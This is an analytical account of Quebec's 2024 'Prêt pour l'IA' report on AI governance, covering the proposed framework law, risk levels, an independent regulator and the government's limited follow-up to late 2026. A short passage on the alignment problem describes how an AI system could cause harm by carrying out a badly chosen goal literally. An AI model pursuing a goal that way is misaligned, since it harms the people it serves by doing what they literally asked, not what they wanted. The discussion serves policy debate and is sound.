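The objection applies less strongly to the Council, which could neither write the law nor enforce it. But the Council had a lot of influence over the advice, since it helped set the themes, chose the leads and wrote the report. Sarah Gagnon-Turcotte, the Council's director for the adoption of innovation and AI, was the staff member mainly responsible for the consultation and co-wrote the report. The three leads on public investment all headed organisations with a direct interest in how the government spends money on AI.

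Still, there were good practical reasons to choose the Council. It had inherited the Forum's knowledge of the AI sector and could start work within weeks. Sirois had spent years getting people from different professions to work together. The Council also gave important roles to people who had no particular reason to promote AI, including the president of a union federation and the chair of the ethics commission. Its guide for participants covered discrimination, disinformation, privacy, energy use and job losses, although the introduction did not mention the loss of human control that worried Bengio.

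Fitzgibbon's argument that responsible AI is easier to adopt is also reasonable up to a point, since companies and citizens are more likely to use systems they trust. But it does not help much with a rule that would protect people by keeping a profitable system off the market, and a body committed to adoption has most reason to hesitate over such a rule. The government could have reduced this problem by having the ethics commission lead the work jointly with the Council and approve the final text. BLG reported that the Council did recommend AI legislation, so its interest in adoption did not stop it from asking for binding rules.

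## The "Prêt pour l'IA" report and what followed

*Prêt pour l'IA*, the Council's final report on the 2023 consultation, makes 12 priority recommendations and 25 complementary ones. The priority recommendations are the measures the Council thought would matter most for governing AI well, and the complementary ones include more of the experts' proposals. Sirois directed the work and signed a foreword. Sarah Gagnon-Turcotte and Réjean Roy of the Council were the principal authors.

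### What Sirois wrote in his own name

In the foreword, Sirois writes that Quebec must make sure the upheaval AI brings is for the better. He wants rules that reflect Quebec's values and protect people's rights while encouraging innovation. He calls the report a first step and asks readers to do all they can to put its recommendations into practice.

That request covers the framework law, the first recommendation, but Sirois's foreword does not mention the law, the authority that would enforce it, or the loss of human control that worried Bengio. The detailed arguments for the law are therefore the Council's, and the foreword shows only that he endorsed them in general terms.

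He is less restrained about the consultation itself and says its scale is still unmatched in the world. But the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI drew more than 1,200 contributions, compared with the Council's 422.

### The framework law

The Council accepts that existing law already applies to AI, including fundamental rights, civil liability, administrative law and privacy legislation. But some of these rules are hard to use. A person who suspects an algorithm of discrimination has to prove it, which can be extremely difficult if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. The law also doesn't clearly define the remedies for victims of algorithmic bias. When a doctor follows bad advice from an AI system, the doctor, the hospital and the developer could each be responsible, but it is unsettled who is.

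The Council therefore asked the government to start work immediately on a framework law, a statute that sets general principles and assigns powers but leaves detailed rules to later regulations. Its principles would draw heavily on the ten in the Montreal Declaration, which experts and citizens drew up in 2017 and 2018. Civil servants and companies see the difficulty of applying the Declaration as one of its main weaknesses. The law would turn some of the Declaration's principles into duties, and regulations would add minimum standards for systems, obligations to assess and reduce risks, and eventually penalties large enough to deter violations.

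The consultation's working group on governance had discussed these questions first. *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle* (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, 2024) collects the group's documents, including a report in which its two leads present the solutions members proposed.

The law would cover public bodies, private organisations and individuals, whether they develop, distribute or use AI. The Council argued for a separate Quebec statute partly because the federal AI bill, part of Bill C-27, applied to neither public bodies nor individuals. The Council also cited the constitutional scholar Benoît Pelletier, who held that Quebec could legislate under its exclusive powers over property, civil rights and local matters, while Ottawa relied on its powers over trade.

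Duties would depend on how much harm a use of AI could do. The Council suggested four levels, much like those in the European Union's AI law:

| Level of risk | Rule | Examples from the Council |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Ban | Surveillance of a population; manipulation of children; scoring citizens by their behaviour |
| High | Binding requirements | Biometric identification in regulated sectors such as aviation or health; management of infrastructure |
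| Limited | Minimum standards of transparency | A chatbot that answers customers online |
| Minimal or none | No particular control | A restaurant booking tool; software that sorts products from an assembly line |

This approach lets officials concentrate on the uses most likely to hurt people. But someone has to assess each use, and the Council concedes that anticipating every risk will be extremely difficult and ranking the known ones will be hard.

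#### The right to know

The Council uses transparency, which most participants in the consultation wanted the law to emphasise, to illustrate how a principle becomes law. The framework law would establish transparency as a principle. It could then give everyone the right to be told explicitly when they are dealing with an AI system while receiving a service from a public body or a company. A regulation could settle details such as when they must be told. If a company's chatbot answered a customer's request for help without disclosing that it was an AI system, the customer could complain to the new authority, which could investigate and impose a penalty.

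Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy act has required companies to tell people when they use personal information to make a fully automated decision about them. The proposed right would also apply to ordinary conversations that lead to no decision.

The example also shows a gap in the four levels. According to the Council, a restaurant booking tool needs no particular control. But if everyone has a right to know, a booking tool that chats with customers would have to identify itself. Either the right would have to override the levels, or the law would need an exception for harmless systems.

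The Council also regards mandatory labels on AI-generated content as a key protection against deepfakes. That seems too hopeful, because identifiable companies have good reason to obey a labelling rule but anonymous people trying to deceive voters do not.

#### Would it hold back innovation?

The Council argued that clear rules would help companies innovate, because companies would know what the law required and customers would trust their products more. It used the business scholar Michael Porter's example of Dutch flower growers, who responded to restrictions on farm chemicals by developing closed greenhouses where plants grow in water and rock wool. This made infestations less likely and reduced the need for fertiliser and pesticide.

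The Dutch case shows that regulation can lead to better products, but it is one favourable example. A regulator can measure pesticide much more easily than the fairness of a hiring system. The growers also saved on chemicals as they complied, while many AI rules would bring a company no such saving.

The Council wanted penalties to vary with company size, so that they would discourage large technology firms from taking excessive risks without scaring off start-ups. Small businesses would get help to comply, since many were already struggling with new privacy requirements. The Council also wanted a "regulatory sandbox", in which a company tests a product on a small scale for a limited time, under supervision and with exemptions from some rules. Canada's securities regulators already ran one for financial technology.

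### An independent authority

The second recommendation was to have an authority independent of the executive enforce the law. It would inspect organisations, certify systems, handle complaints, impose administrative penalties and write at least some of the regulations. It would also educate the public and help organisations to comply. The Council left open whether the government should create a new body or give the job to an existing one. Spain had just set up an agency for the similar role that EU law would require, and France was considering giving that role to its data-protection regulator.

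The main argument was that an expert regulator could act faster. If a system classed as limited risk became more capable and more dangerous, the regulator could move it to a higher level without waiting for ministers or legislators.

The Council offered two Quebec precedents. The Autorité des marchés financiers, which regulates finance, enforces a long list of statutes, several of which let it make regulations. The Office des professions supervises the regulated professions under the Professional Code, a framework law supplemented by 25 more specific statutes. The finance minister must approve the financial regulator's regulations under Quebec's Securities Act, which weakens the first precedent. An AI authority on the same model would still depend on a minister for new rules and would lose some of the speed that was the reason for having it.

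The privacy commission, the human rights commission, the ombudsman and the consumer protection office would continue to work in their own fields, and the authority would coordinate them and lend them expertise. If an AI system violated Quebecers' privacy, for instance, the authority could investigate together with the provincial and federal privacy regulators. Sharing oversight makes sense because a hospital's AI system raises different problems from a bank's, but it could also produce disputes over who is in charge. The Council left the division of powers for later work.

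An unelected body that writes rules, investigates breaches and punishes them has a lot of power, so the Council proposed consultation on every draft regulation and periodic reviews of how much authority the body should have. It also wanted a permanent forum for citizens, regulators and the AI sector, modelled on the one attached to Quebec's health and welfare commissioner. In that forum, 18 citizens and 9 experts serve three-year terms and meet three to five times a year.

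### Powerful systems and the alignment problem

Grading AI by its use works badly for models with no particular use. In a box on high-capacity systems (box 9), the Council makes an exception for foundation models (its examples are GPT-3, LLaMA and DALL-E), which developers train on very large amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. The exception also covers any future system that reaches general intelligence. The Council writes that caution "could" require specific rules for such systems to avoid a loss of control.

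The chapter on regulation comes no closer than this to Bengio's main concern, and the point is not among the Council's 37 recommendations. The Council proposes no safety tests, no capability threshold above which rules would apply, and no power to stop a dangerous model. Quebec would have had limited influence over companies that train their largest models elsewhere, but it could have set conditions for selling or using those models in the province.

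Another box (box 22) is titled "The alignment challenge: King Midas and AI". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. In the myth, Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, gets his wish, and can no longer eat. Researchers use the story to explain how a system could do harm by fulfilling a badly chosen goal exactly as stated. The box is in the chapter on research funding, and the sixth priority recommendation is for more research on AI safety. So the Council treated alignment mainly as a research subject, and gave the proposed regulator no specific task related to it.

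### The other recommendations

The remaining ten priorities are mostly about preparing Quebec to use AI. The Council wanted the government to modernise labour law and social policy, teach AI literacy from kindergarten to university, and train people to train workers. It asked for more money for research, especially in the social sciences, and for companies that build tools to test and certify AI systems. It also asked for more computing power, partly through an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members would share a cost of billions of dollars. It recommended a collection of cultural material in French and Indigenous languages, a strategy for sharing data between sectors, and funding for ambitious AI projects in public services. Finally, it wanted the government to appoint a temporary steering committee within three months to decide who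 should carry out each recommendation and when. The complementary measures include a public register of the AI systems that the state uses and a stronger role for Quebec's elections agency in studying AI's effect on voting.

### Reactions

The Confédération des syndicats nationaux (CSN), one of Quebec's large union federations, broadly welcomed the recommendations on the day they came out. It wanted a framework law as soon as possible, but insisted that unions and workers be at the centre of both drafting the law and applying it in workplaces. The CSN said it agreed with Fitzgibbon that Quebec needed governance based on trust, which would allow ethical and responsible AI while limiting job losses. Its position was close to that of the Council, which had proposed a forum for employers and unions to discuss AI, but the CSN wanted more influence over the law itself.

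Fitzgibbon supported trustworthy AI without promising to legislate. Éric Caire, then minister of cybersecurity and digital technology, was responsible for AI in the government's own operations. A release from the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique presented AI as a way to make public administration accessible and efficient.

The research consortium IVADO (2024) called the report a "visionary move" and said its direction fitted IVADO's mission and its research programme on responsible AI. That programme also stood to benefit from the research spending the Council wanted. Obvia (2024), the observatory on AI's social effects, stressed that Quebec's rules must take account of standards adopted elsewhere for the province to remain attractive and competitive. The heads of IVADO and Obvia had co-led parts of the consultation, so their approval is weak evidence of how outsiders received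 the report.

Obvia's point is also the most obvious objection to a provincial law, since a company that sells across Canada might have to follow one set of rules in Quebec and another elsewhere. The Council had anticipated this and wanted the law to fit with federal and international standards so that it would not become a trade barrier, although it thought Quebec could go beyond them. The objection weakened somewhat when Bill C-27 died with the prorogation of Parliament in January 2025, because Quebec no longer had to fit its law around that bill. But the bill's death also meant that a provincial law might impose duties on companies that their competitors in other provinces did not have.

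### What the government did

The government responded most clearly by regulating its own use of AI. A ministerial order of 27 June 2024 set out principles for the use of AI by public bodies, and the government revised them on 3 December 2025. It also adopted a set of AI measures for 2024 to 2026.

The principles address one part of the Council's advice, that the government strengthen and speed up its internal rules, which predated ChatGPT. But they do not bind private companies, so they do not help the customer in the Council's example. A minister can also change an order without a vote in the legislature, so it is a less durable protection than a statute.

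By June 2026, 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 AI projects, according to Jonathan Kelly, an assistant deputy minister, in L'Écho de Laval's *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire*. The projects included image processing, forecasting and help with decisions. The declarations give the government an inventory, but the Council had asked for a register that the public could consult.

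The government was more cautious about using AI to communicate with citizens directly. It dropped a planned generative chatbot for its main website after a trial in 2024 showed too many errors, and Kelly gave no date for another attempt. For now it prefers to give such tools to its employees. A call-centre worker, for example, can ask an AI assistant for information while a citizen is on the line. The Council's proposed right to know might not apply to that call, because its wording covers only people who interact with an AI system themselves, and the citizen is talking to the worker.

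Quebec did legislate on culture. The Council had encouraged the government to use every means, including legislation, to make French-language and Indigenous works easier to find on streaming platforms. According to the Gouvernement du Québec, a committee reporting to the culture minister later made 30 recommendations on cultural sovereignty in the age of AI, some of them about implementing such a law. The law deals with one effect of recommendation algorithms and is no substitute for general rules on AI.

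Quebec had three premiers in 2026. François Legault, whose government had commissioned the consultation, resigned on 15 April, and Christine Fréchette replaced him the same day (Arbour, Bélanger and colleagues, 2026, *Coups d'œil parlementaires*). Fréchette knew the Council's work because she had been its minister in 2024, but her government had little time to pass laws. The legislature reopened on 5 May and finished its spring sittings in June, and a general election followed in the autumn. Any bill it had not passed by then lapsed.

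The new premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, named Anne Nguyen minister delegate for AI and digital technology on 21 October. He had praised her AI expertise during the campaign, according to CIME's *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026). Her appointment does not commit the government to the Council's law.

As of early December 2026, nearly three years after the Council asked the government to begin "without delay", Quebec appears to have neither an AI framework law nor an independent authority to enforce one.

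### Sirois on AI since the report

In his known statements on AI after the report, Sirois supported the government and said little about regulation. In the release from the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, he praised Caire's leadership in using AI in public administration. He called *Prêt pour l'IA* an important milestone that allowed the whole sector to move towards responsible AI "with pace and rigour", and described the government's announcement as another important step. He did not mention the framework law that the report had recommended.

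By 2026 he was talking mostly about productivity and the value that companies get from innovation, though the Council still had an action plan on AI that year. 98.5 Montréal's summary of his interview on 1 December mentions neither AI regulation nor the law. The omission alone means little, because the interview was about business innovation and lasted seven minutes.

Sirois may be pressing for the law in private, since his job is to advise ministers. His last known public call to carry out the recommendations was in the January 2024 foreword.
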